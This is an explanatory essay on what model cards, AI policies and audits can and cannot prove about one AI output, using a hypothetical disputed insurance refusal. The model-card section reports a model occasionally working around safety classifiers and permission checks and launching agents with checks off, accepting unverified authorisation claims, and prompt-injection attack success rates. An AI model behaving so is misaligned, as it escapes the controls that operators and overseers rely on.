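# Model cards, AI policies and periodic audits: what they can and cannot show about an individual AI output

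## The three instruments and the question they are asked

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) usually rely on three kinds of document to show that they have it under control: a description of the model, written by its developer; a policy on how staff may use it; and the report of an audit, which is a periodic, often annual, check against stated criteria. These documents cover a system, a rule or a period, but complaints, lawsuits and incident reports tend to concern a single output from a single day. The documents then have to serve as evidence on a question they were not written to address.

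A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. An insurer uses a language model to assess 200,000 claims a year, and the model refuses 40,000 of them. A software supplier hosts the model on its own computers, and the insurer uses it over the internet. The supplier's model card reports that experts agreed with 97% of the model's refusals on a test set. The insurer's policy requires a person to review every refusal. In the annual audit, auditors sampled 300 refusals and found that all of them had been reviewed. In November, a customer disputes a refusal made on 14 May.

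Even if all of those documents are accurate and the complaints handler quotes each of them, the customer can reasonably answer that they are about claims in general. This customer wants to know which papers the model received with the claim, what it produced, whether somebody read the result before the letter went out, and whether the refusal was right under the insurance contract. An output here means one thing that an AI system produced on one occasion, such as a score, a label or a letter. The customer is asking about a use, which is the whole occasion: the request, the material that came with it, the model and its settings, any checks, the output, and what people did with it.

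Two organisations are involved in that use. The software supplier is the provider, which supplies the AI system, and the insurer is the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Both terms are defined in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, from its online edition of the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal non-professional use.

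One organisation can be both provider and deployer. If the insurer had built its own claims software around a general-purpose model and run it under its own name, it would probably count as a provider as well. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, makes the same point about public bodies that build a classifier on a bought-in model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which model developers, firms that adapt the model, platform operators and deployers share responsibility for one composite system. Who holds which role matters early to anyone gathering evidence, because the provider writes the model card and the deployer writes the policy.

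### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a developer's structured description of a trained model's intended use, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They proposed it because people who wanted to use a model could not learn about its systematic errors before they used it. In commercial face recognition, for example, such errors had come to light only after the people affected reported them.

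The remedy was the model card, a document of one or two pages with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Developers were to break the results down by group, for instance by age, gender, and the two combined, and to issue a new card with each release. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for new cards with a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth handled the same words more evenly, so a reader who relied on one version's card would misjudge the other.

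The developer writes the model card at release, mostly for engineers comparing models, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, and policymakers working out where a model may fail. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model would use the card to pursue remedies, which is roughly the position of the insurer's customer. They acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as whoever writes it.

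A system card is longer than a model card because it also covers the product and safeguards around the model. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) justifies the added scope on the grounds that people rarely encounter a model on its own. Meta's image classifiers all predict what is in a picture, but one product may use the prediction to flag harmful content and another to choose which posts to recommend. A reader of the classifier's model card would learn little about either use. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. The first example covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta warned that a single card might not be equally relevant to every reader, because the company continually tests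 new versions of the product on users.

AI developers have since used the name for much longer documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes them as technical reports on how developers built, tested and released a system. The change came partly because the older format was too limited. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the guidance for model cards predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. The Simula analysis examines a card from the AI developer Anthropic that covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

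### AI policies

An AI policy is an organisation's written rules on how people may build or use AI and who must check it. It specifies who may use which systems, for what purposes and with whose approval. The deployer's management normally writes it before use begins, for the staff who will work with the system. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) explains that a policy sets out how a system must operate, whereas cards describe how developers built and evaluated it.

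Organisations seldom keep the rules in one place; according to Mavračić, they spread them across contracts, risk registers and process documents. A single policy may also not cover the decision in dispute. Stanford University's framework, for example, covers the security of AI systems that the university uses, builds or buys, but not grading policy or employment decisions.

Outside bodies publish models for such rules, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. The UK government has a self-assessment questionnaire, updated in February 2026. The first question in its section on internal processes is whether the organisation maintains an "AI system record", a term that could mislead anyone handling a complaint. It means an inventory of the organisation's AI systems and the documents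 about them, so an insurer could truthfully answer yes without having any record about 14 May.

### Periodic audits

A periodic audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, repeated at intervals and covering a defined period. In AI, the word "audit" is used much more broadly. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) applies it to examinations before deployment, after a particular event, at intervals or continuously.

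Outside journalists and academics did much of the early auditing of AI, testing systems already in use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for companies to audit their own products before launch. A dedicated team of employees works through five stages (scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection) and compares the planned product with the company's declared principles. The audit's readers are also mostly inside the company, and they have to decide whether to launch, change or drop the product. Model cards are among the documents the auditors collect, and five of the paper's nine authors had also worked on the model card paper.

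The insurer's audit is simpler. The auditors check whether staff followed a rule over the past year. They write for the board, and perhaps for a regulator or a large client, who must decide whether the review of refusals works well enough to leave unchanged. Diakopoulos cautions that somebody else has to understand the information an audit produces and act on it, which applies here too.

### What the documents are good for

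These documents can be better evidence than any single case for the decisions they were written to inform. Someone choosing a system has no disputed output yet and needs rates. Anthropic (2026) reports a test in which attackers hid instructions in material that a model would read while working, such as emails and web pages. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5. A firm choosing an inbox assistant can act on those numbers, and a transcript of one failed attack would help it much less.

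A buyer can also learn from a card that a model is wrong for the job. The toxicity classifier's card lists fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals among the model's limits. A website owner planning automatic bans would want to know this before building anything.

Policies create duties. The complaint that nobody reviewed the refusal of 14 May has force because the insurer has a rule requiring someone to review it. The law often leaves the details of such rules to the organisation. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they expect testing and oversight but leave important choices of measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. Those organisations then have to make the choices and write them down. Yorke also says that the existence of a requirement does not establish that the checks work.

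Audits, and the group-by-group results in a good model card, show patterns that nobody could see in a single file. Mitchell and colleagues recall a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others argued that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, which shows only when someone counts hires by race and sex together. Similarly, if the insurer refused claims from one district twice as often as similar claims from the next, each refusal might still look defensible on its own.

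### Statements about a system, questions about a case

A system-level statement, such as an error rate or a rule, is about a model, an organisation or a period. A case-level question is about what happened in one identified use. The insurer has the system-level statements on the left, and its customer has the case-level questions on the right.

| System-level statement | Case-level question about 14 May |
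|---|---|
| Experts agreed with 97% of refusals on a test set. | Was this refusal right, given the papers in this claim? |
| A person must review every refusal. | Who reviewed this one, and what did they look at? |
| Auditors found no unreviewed refusal in a sample of 300. | Was this claim in the sample? If it was not, what shows that a review took place? |

Several works on AI accountability distinguish individual decisions from the systems and processes that produce them. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) separates accountability for products, for processes and for decisions. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, says that the record of a decision may cite model cards, among other things, but that none of these is itself the record of a particular decision. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a proposal for controlling small language models while they run, similarly objects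 that model cards are static and do not capture the decisions made in individual interactions.

According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), investigators of failed automated systems repeatedly find that an organisation complied with the formal requirements but still cannot reconstruct how it reached the decision. Raji and colleagues had seen part of this problem in 2020. They conceded that a model's output can be hard to trace back to the requirements behind it, since developers may never have written those down, and they proposed better documentation before launch. Such documentation would help the insurer explain what the model was for, but it would not show which papers were submitted with the claim.

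A system-level figure can also fail to describe a single output because the two came from different configurations. Configuration means everything besides the input that can change an output, including the model version, its standing instructions, the sampling settings (which govern how much chance enters into the choice of each word), the index of documents it can search, the tools it can call, and the software and hardware that run it. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite sides of political topics. The model acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time through the service for outside developers, with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where the company's standing instructions direct it to engage even-handedly. Both figures are correct, so a person asking about one answer would first have to find out which service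 it came from. Similarly, the supplier's 97% applies to the configuration the supplier tested, and the claim of 14 May went through whichever configuration was running that day.

Individual outputs can change even when overall accuracy hardly does. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics under eight configurations, which varied, for example, in whether the prompt included worked examples or asked for reasoning. Accuracy against human coders' labels stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions did not get the same label under all eight configurations. Some of this variation would occur even if the configuration stayed the same. When Yorke later ran one setup five times, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. The study also covered only one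 task and one model, so the 24.3% is not an estimate of how often labels would change for insurance claims.

In one of the questions, from March 2006, an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders had filed it under law and crime. Five configurations agreed, and three chose social welfare. Both labels are reasonable, and someone counting topics across the whole period, 1997 to 2008, would barely notice the switch, because the same five topics were the most common under every configuration.

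## From a statement about a system to a finding about one output

The insurer's customer wants to know whether the refusal of 14 May was right, but the complaint also raises other questions. A complaints handler first has to establish whether the model handled the claim at all, which the customer cannot tell from the letter. The table below divides the complaint into nine questions and lists the general documents relevant to each, along with the evidence that would settle it for this claim.

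| Question | General document | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI used? | AI policy: where staff may use it | An entry that links this claim to a request to the model |
| Which model and configuration? | Model card: the version tested | The version and settings noted with the request |
| What did it receive? | Model card: the inputs it is meant for | The request itself, with the papers attached |
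| What did it return? | None | The output as it stood before anyone edited it |
| Did the required check run? | AI policy: the rule; audit: how often staff followed it | The result of the check for this claim |
| Did a person review it? | AI policy and audit, as above | Who opened the claim, when, what they saw and what they decided |
| Was the output right? | Model card: the error rate | A fresh assessment of the papers against the contract |
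| Why did it come out so? | Model card: known weaknesses | The papers, the reviewer's reasons, and tests that change one detail at a time |
| Will it recur? | Model card and audit: rates over many cases | The cause, and tests on similar claims |

The required check has its own row, separate from human review, because it may be automatic. For example, software might compare the policy number on the papers with the customer's account.

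Answering one question often leaves the next one open. For example, knowing whether anyone reviewed a refusal does not establish whether it was right, because a reviewer may have read every page and still approved a wrong refusal, and an unreviewed refusal may have been right. Brandes likewise treats the truth of a record and the merits of the decision as separate matters. Some questions may be impossible to answer because nobody kept the evidence.

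The question "Why did the system produce this output?" is ambiguous. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, distinguishes explanations of five things: the steps people and software took, the design of the model, the data, the model's inner workings, and the main factors behind the result. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected mortgage applicant is entitled to know the main factors, such as a low credit score or high debts, but the lender does not have to explain how it weighed everything it considered. Nobody can yet give such an account for a large language model, and Debevoise warns that the model's own answer will almost certainly be inaccurate.

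The insurer's customer probably also wants to know the main factors in the refusal, which are the contract exclusion the insurer applied and the document that led to it. These would explain the refusal, but the insurer might still have been wrong to apply the exclusion.

### What an error rate leaves open

The supplier's 97% figure does not show whether this particular refusal was right. If the figure holds for the insurer's real claims, and the experts were correct whenever they disagreed with the model, then 3% of the 40,000 refusals each year, or 1,200, would be wrong.

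But this customer is in the smaller group of people who disputed a refusal, and people who were wrongly refused have more reason to dispute it. Suppose 40% of people who were wrongly refused dispute the decision, compared with 2% of those who were rightly refused.

| | Refusals | Disputed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,200 | 480 |
| Right | 38,800 | 776 |
| Total | 40,000 | 1,256 |

Of the 1,256 disputed refusals, 480 (about 38%) are wrong, compared with 3% of all refusals. The share is higher because a wrong refusal is 20 times as likely as a right one to be disputed, which raises the odds of an error from 3:97 among all refusals to 60:97 among disputed ones. A handler who relies on the model's 97% accuracy will greatly underestimate how many complaints are justified.

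The 38% is useful for deciding how many handlers to employ, or whether to reassess every disputed refusal, but it does not decide this complaint. If the insurer dismissed every dispute because most disputed refusals are right, it would turn away 480 people with valid claims, while paying every dispute would mean paying 776 claims it did not owe. Somebody has to read the papers and the contract to tell which claims are valid. Neither percentage helps with the other questions in the dispute, such as whether anyone read the output on 14 May.

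### Reference classes

The chance of an error was 3% among all refusals but 38% among disputed refusals, and the same claim belongs to many other groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes, called this the problem of the reference class. To give a single event a probability, one must first place it in a class of similar events, and different classes give different probabilities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example from insurance. An insurer that asks only for a client's age will calculate the risk for people born in the same year, but will get a different figure if it groups the client with other men instead. The insurer can't settle which figure is correct by measuring the client's own risk, because it can observe only what happens to the client, which depends partly on chance.

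Suppose the claim of 14 May was for a burst pipe and included a handwritten invoice. Experts might agree with 99% of the model's refusals of burst-pipe claims, but with only 85% of its refusals of claims with handwritten invoices. This claim belongs to both groups, so either figure could be applied to it. The test set may contain only four burst-pipe claims with handwritten invoices, which is too few for a reliable rate. If the group is narrowed further by district and age of the building, there may be no matching test cases from which to calculate a rate.

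*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes an electricity company whose model predicts a 5% chance of an unpaid debt for people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987. Alice fits the description and has never missed a payment. The company may be right about the group and still have no good reason to demand a large deposit from her, since her payment history also puts her in another group.

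Calling the percentage a degree of confidence instead of a frequency does not solve the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including degree of belief, face versions of the same problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues instead that there is no real problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. (A method is calibrated on a group if, for example, the events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.) This is sensible advice for an insurer choosing a model, but it is less useful to a customer who cares about one claim, and about something that has already happened.

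In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much predictions for one person can vary among models that perform well overall. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. The models came from 594 training set-ups, each repeated on 100 random samples. The set-ups differed in the type of model, the definition of tumour size, the treatment of missing values, and whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

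On average, the models ranked a patient with cancer above a patient without it more than nine times out of ten. But even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one patient they spanned 99. Surgeons commonly use a 10% risk threshold. On average, 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side of that threshold from the majority, compared with 1% when the researchers varied only the random sample. More data therefore removed most of the variation due to sampling, but not the variation due to the choices people made when they built the models.

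The larger training samples were synthetic, and malignant tumours were common in the data, which widens the ranges. Barreñada and colleagues do not want doctors to abandon such models, because a model can improve decisions across many patients without giving a trustworthy estimate for each. An insurer could defend its use of a claims model in the same way, but it would still owe this customer an answer about their own claim.

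### From the test set to real claims

The calculation above assumed that the 97% from the supplier's test also applies to the insurer's work. Barreñada and colleagues explain that such figures may not carry over, because organisations measure things differently and populations change between places and over time. The supplier may have tested clean scans, whereas the insurer's customers send photographs taken on a kitchen table, and the contracts in the test may have had different exclusions. Yorke suggests that a short assurance record should identify the model version and configuration tested, and which cases were included and left out. If the supplier dropped illegible papers before testing, the 97% does not cover them.

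A modest gap can reverse the conclusion. If the model were wrong in 6% of real refusals and people complained at the same rates as before, 960 of 1,712 disputed refusals (56%) would be wrong. The refusal of 14 May would then be probably wrong instead of probably right, even though nobody had learned anything new about the claim.

### Group evidence in court

Courts face the same difficulty with scientific testimony. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, point out that scientists usually study groups, while a trial court has to decide about one person. They call the inference from the group to the individual "G2i". They distinguish framework evidence, which describes a general finding, from diagnostic evidence, which applies that finding to the case at hand.

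In their example, a 38-year-old woman with breast cancer sues a doctor who did not recommend a mammogram. One expert gives framework evidence, testifying that, according to research, the best age for a mammogram is between 40 and 50. Another, who has seen hundreds of patients, some with similar histories, gives diagnostic evidence, testifying that this woman should have had one at 35. Faigman and colleagues want courts to apply different standards to the two kinds of evidence, and complain that judges rarely explain why they let an expert go beyond the general research.

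A model card is framework evidence in this sense. An engineer who testifies that the model misread this customer's invoice is giving diagnostic evidence, and needs a way of knowing that, which general expertise may not provide. According to a brief from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, determining whether benzene caused a particular case of leukaemia is exceedingly difficult, even though researchers know that benzene can cause cancer.

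Injury law calls the two steps general causation and specific causation. As *Differential Etiology* explains, general causation concerns whether an exposure can cause the injury in anyone, and specific causation concerns whether that exposure, rather than something else, caused this claimant's injury. If tests showed that the model sometimes misreads handwritten dates, the customer would still need evidence that it misread this date and that the mistake led to the refusal.

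In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered how far a claimant can rely on statistics. Mrs Costello had died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The trial judge found that asbestos at her workplace had raised her risk by 18%, from 24 to about 28 cases per million. Her employer argued that the claim should fail unless the exposure had at least doubled the risk. On this reasoning, if an exposure more than doubles a risk, more than half of the exposed people who fall ill would have stayed well without it, so the exposure is more likely than not to have caused any one person's illness.

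Lord Rodger, one of the judges, objected that this proves a probability and not a fact. He discussed 100 workers exposed to brick dust, of whom 30 would develop dermatitis if they could shower after work and 70 if they could not. A man who had no shower and developed dermatitis is either one of the 30 who would have had it anyway or one of the other 40. He is more likely to be one of the 40, but we can't tell from the numbers whether he is. Unless a special rule applied, Lord Rodger would require further evidence that was not statistical. For instance, if a drug is strongly associated with a condition, it may be enough that the claimant developed the condition immediately after taking it.

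Lord Phillips was more willing to rely on statistics. He saw no reason in principle why courts should not use them to identify the probable cause among several alternatives, though he thought a risk only just over double was a tenuous basis for doing so. Neither view decided the appeal, because Mrs Costello's estate won under a special rule for mesothelioma, which requires only that the defendant materially increased the risk. The courts had created that rule because medical science cannot trace the disease to its source.

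### The Blue Bus and the gatecrashers

Philosophers and legal scholars have reduced the problem to imaginary cases in which the only evidence is a statistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes the best known. In one, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind and the only witness. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the town's buses, and Red Bus owns the rest. In another, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers, who issued no tickets, sue one spectator for the price of admission.

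In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. These two claims, with probabilities of 80% and 50.1%, both seem to meet that standard, yet most people think both should fail. Such evidence is called naked statistical evidence, and there are several explanations of what it lacks.

One concerns what happens when the evidence misleads. Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, describes the philosopher Martin Smith's version. If a witness says that the bus was blue and it was not, something must have gone wrong, such as a hallucination or a false sign on the bus. If the evidence was only statistical and the bus belonged to the smaller company, there is nothing to explain. Similarly, nobody has to account for a refusal that falls within the model's 3%. But if an entry shows that an employee opened the claim on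 14 May and she was on holiday that day, the insurer has to explain how the entry came to be there.

Another explanation is that the evidence is suspiciously thin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars would rule against a party that fails to produce evidence one would reasonably expect. Critics reply that this works less well for the rodeo, where the lack of evidence is part of the example. It works better for the insurer, which chose what to keep about each claim. If an organisation could have recorded a review but offers an audit figure instead, it is reasonable to ask why.

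Another problem is that the same evidence can be used against everyone. If 50.1% is enough against one spectator, it is enough against all 1,000. In Krauss's example with one-dollar tickets, the organisers could collect $1,000 when they were owed $501. Similarly, if the insurer cited the 97% to every customer who complained, it would defeat the 480 good complaints along with the 776 bad ones.

Krauss considers one possible fix, which is to make each spectator pay about 51 cents. The insurer would similarly pay every complainant 38% of their claim. If the claims were of equal size, the total would be about right, but every payment would be wrong.

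Krauss nevertheless thinks that statistical evidence should be able to decide a case by itself. He cites the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that "all evidence is probabilistic" and that statistical evidence is just explicitly so. Believing a witness also means putting them in a class, such as people who saw something at night from a distance, who are often wrong. The philosopher Lewis Ross also rejects blanket criticism of bare statistics, and would reconsider the usual reaction to the Blue Bus case.

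Courts sometimes accept statistics. Some American appellate courts have upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on a DNA match from a database search, where the chance that another person would match was minute. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories*, nobody could tell which of several companies had made the drug that harmed the claimant, so the court let her recover from the makers according to their market shares. In *Tyson Foods v Bouaphakeo*, workers at a meat plant sued for unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear, and the court let them rely on average times.

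Krauss observes that courts tend to accept such evidence where no one can gather evidence about the individual, because injured people would otherwise have no remedy. That reasoning could help a customer who has no access to the insurer's systems, but it gives little help to an insurer that could have kept the evidence and did not.

Employment discrimination differs because the claim may be about a pattern, and a hiring rate is direct evidence of that pattern. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, argues that the philosophical debate has neglected what a statistic is supposed to be evidence of. The supplier's 97% is evidence of how often experts agreed with the model. It is also some evidence that a given refusal was right, but it is no evidence that a person reviewed that refusal.

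### When general evidence is enough

General evidence can settle a single case when it allows no exceptions. Suppose the customer suspects that an old claim counted against her. If the configuration running on 14 May gave the model no access to earlier claims, and her papers did not mention one, the handler can conclude that the model did not take the old claim into account, without knowing how it reached its result.

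A defect that affects every output works in the same way. If, between 10 and 18 May, a faulty update cut off every document after its tenth page, the model did not receive page 12 of this customer's papers. Somebody would have to read page 12 to find out whether it would have changed the result. The insurer could also reopen every refusal from those nine days without first working out which were wrong.

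The same kind of proof may be possible for human review. If the claims software cannot send a refusal letter until a staff member presses "approve", the letter is evidence that someone pressed the button, but not that they read the claim.

In all of these examples, the handler still needs a fact or two about the particular case, such as whether the claim went through that configuration, whether it fell within the nine days, or whether the letter went out through the normal software. These facts are usually much easier to establish than the output's whole history. But the general statement has to be true without exception throughout the period. If the approval step worked in 99% of cases, or staff could switch it off when they were busy, the insurer can only say how likely it is that the step worked in this case.

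## Reading a model card for evidence about one output

A few statements in a model card hold without exception, so they can settle a point in a single case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that Claude produces only text and that its knowledge ends in June 2026. If an insurance contract changed in August, the model could have learned of the change only from the material it received with a claim or from a search. But most of the card's 200-odd pages report test results, which need more careful handling in a dispute about one output.

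### Version and date

A reader should check the version and date first, because they can rule the card out. Suppose the insurer's supplier now runs its claims software on Claude Fable, and the disputed refusal dates from 14 May 2026. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June and the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September, and announced the next version on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A complaints handler looking in November would find only cards for models released after the refusal. The software must have used a different model in May, and the handler needs that model's card.

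Which copy of the card the handler has also matters. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected it. Some charts had the name Mythos instead of Fable, and the card gave the wrong effort setting for Fable's best result on one test. Anyone who had saved the first copy would have credited those results to the wrong configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log. OpenAI issued a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update to those two models, so the name "GPT-6 Sol" may not be enough to identify the right document.

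For the other fields, suppose instead that the insurer refused the claim on 14 October, when the software ran on Fable 5.1.

### Intended use and tests

The original model card format had a heading for intended use. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic refers readers to a separate Usage Policy, which sets out prohibited uses and the conditions for high-risk ones. The handler therefore needs the policy in force on 14 October as well as the card.

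Using a model outside its permitted scope mainly affects who is responsible. If the developer required a qualified person to check every insurance decision, and the supplier's software sent refusals out unchecked, the supplier could hardly blame the developer for a mistake that a check would have caught. Even so, the refusal might have been correct under the insurance contract.

The tests in the Fable 5.1 card include software engineering, law, healthcare, office documents and charts, but the contents list has no heading for insurance claims. Some insurance work may fall under the broader tests of professional tasks, but a supplier who cites those scores as evidence of accuracy on claims is extrapolating from other work. The customer can therefore ask what tests the supplier and the insurer ran themselves. If they ran none, the insurer let a model assess claims without knowing how often it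 got them wrong, which is a serious criticism even if this refusal turns out to be right.

Anyone who quotes a score should also check which configuration was tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying abilities and Fable 5.1 to match what ordinary users get, and it notes which one it used. Its standard safety tests used Mythos 5.1, which most customers cannot buy. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and the outside evaluators it engaged sometimes tested other versions of the model, such as one without the training that teaches it to avoid harmful answers.

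### Results by group and known weaknesses

Readers can use results by group to decide which outputs to check more closely. The Fable 5.1 card has sections on political bias, a benchmark for bias in question answering, and two multilingual benchmarks, and Anthropic warns that output quality varies by language. If the customer had sent a repair bill in Polish, a poor result for Polish would be a good reason to have someone reread the bill. A good result, like any low error rate, would not show that the refusal was correct. The bias tests are even less relevant to the dispute, since a model can answer test questions fairly and still be part of a product that refuses one district's claims too often.

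Published weaknesses are often more useful to a complainant than scores. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Suppose an employee of the insurer told the model that a manager had approved skipping the check on policy numbers, when no manager had. A handler who has read the card knows to look for such a message in the request. The supplier would also find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. To show that the weakness contributed to the error on 14 October, the handler still needs the request and the output.

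The supplier may also use a published warning to argue that the insurer knew about the weakness and used the model anyway. Whether that is a good defence depends on what the supplier told the insurer and what the insurer could do about it. If only the supplier could change the software's instructions, warning the insurer would have achieved little.

Claims of improvement are weaker evidence than warnings. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs, meaning to treat material as present when nobody supplied it. The insurer cannot use this to rule out an invented invoice in October. The quickest way to find out is to check whether the file contains every document the output mentions.

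### Safeguards

An output can reflect a model's safeguards more than the merits of the request. Fable 5.1's safeguards include classifiers, filters that block exchanges on subjects such as hacking. Anthropic expects them to block some harmless exchanges too, though fewer than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch.

If the disputed claim was for losses from a cyberattack, its papers might have described how the attacker got in. A handler who knew about the filters would check whether one had interrupted the assessment. Without the card, the handler might not think to check, and might treat an incomplete assessment as the model's full assessment of the claim.

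Anthropic also reports safeguard failures from monitoring of its internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, it detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching other agents with those checks switched off. Anthropic measured this rate in its own work under its own controls, so the rate is little help to a customer who suspects that the claims software skipped a check.

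### The model in the card and the product in use

The developer's tests cannot cover the instructions, scanning software and file search that a supplier adds. The safety instructions on claude.ai alone improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, and instructions alone also made a difference in the political test of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The tools around a model can also cause problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card for the next version, quotes Anthropic on a risk exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's abilities. Similarly, a wrong refusal could come from a scanner that garbled the customer's invoice. The model card would contain nothing about the scanner, and the model might have reasoned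 well from the text it received.

A model other than the one named in the contract may have produced the output. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer some queries instead, in under 5% of sessions on average. The Fable 5.1 card also has a section on fallback. If a different model took over during the assessment of this claim, the handler needs to consult that model's card, and can learn of the switch only from records of the request.

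Scores are also averages, and an average can hide a change that matters to one customer. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 factual questions without letting it look anything up, it declined less often than Mythos 5 did, and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was only slightly lower, within the margin of error, so someone comparing just the two scores would miss the increase in wrong answers. This test has limited relevance to insurance claims, where the model mostly works from the papers, but a score for reading invoices could hide a similar change.

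### What developers disclose

Developers decide most of what goes into a model card. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people outside the industry between July and October 2023, all legal experts or members of civil society organisations who work on AI policy, and showed them completed examples of such documents. The interviewees valued the documents but feared that companies would show off their admirable models instead of documenting the riskiest ones. They also worried that companies would put users' needs second, rely too much on transparency to bring about change, and push the duty of responsible use onto users. The group was small, with 16 of the 19 based in the United States, and the study did not measure how often companies behave this way.

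The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure, but it scores companies, not individual model cards. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which others build products.) For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Each indicator measures whether the company discloses a specific piece of information about how it built its main model, the model itself, or the model's use after release. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

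The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in the Index itself. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, all with low scores, without which the 2025 average would be about 49.

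Some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google released the model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter. A person with a complaint about an early Gemini 2.5 output might have had no model card to consult.

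The gaps are largest where a complainant would most want information. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. Companies published more about their tests, but often didn't describe the methods well enough for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may partly reflect memorization, and the model may do worse on a claim that wasn't in that data.

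Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on even basic information about their models, such as size, components, and the kinds of input and output they handle. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did considerably better, which is mildly encouraging for an insurer. But a high score means that a company published a lot about its model, and an insurer could still use that model badly.

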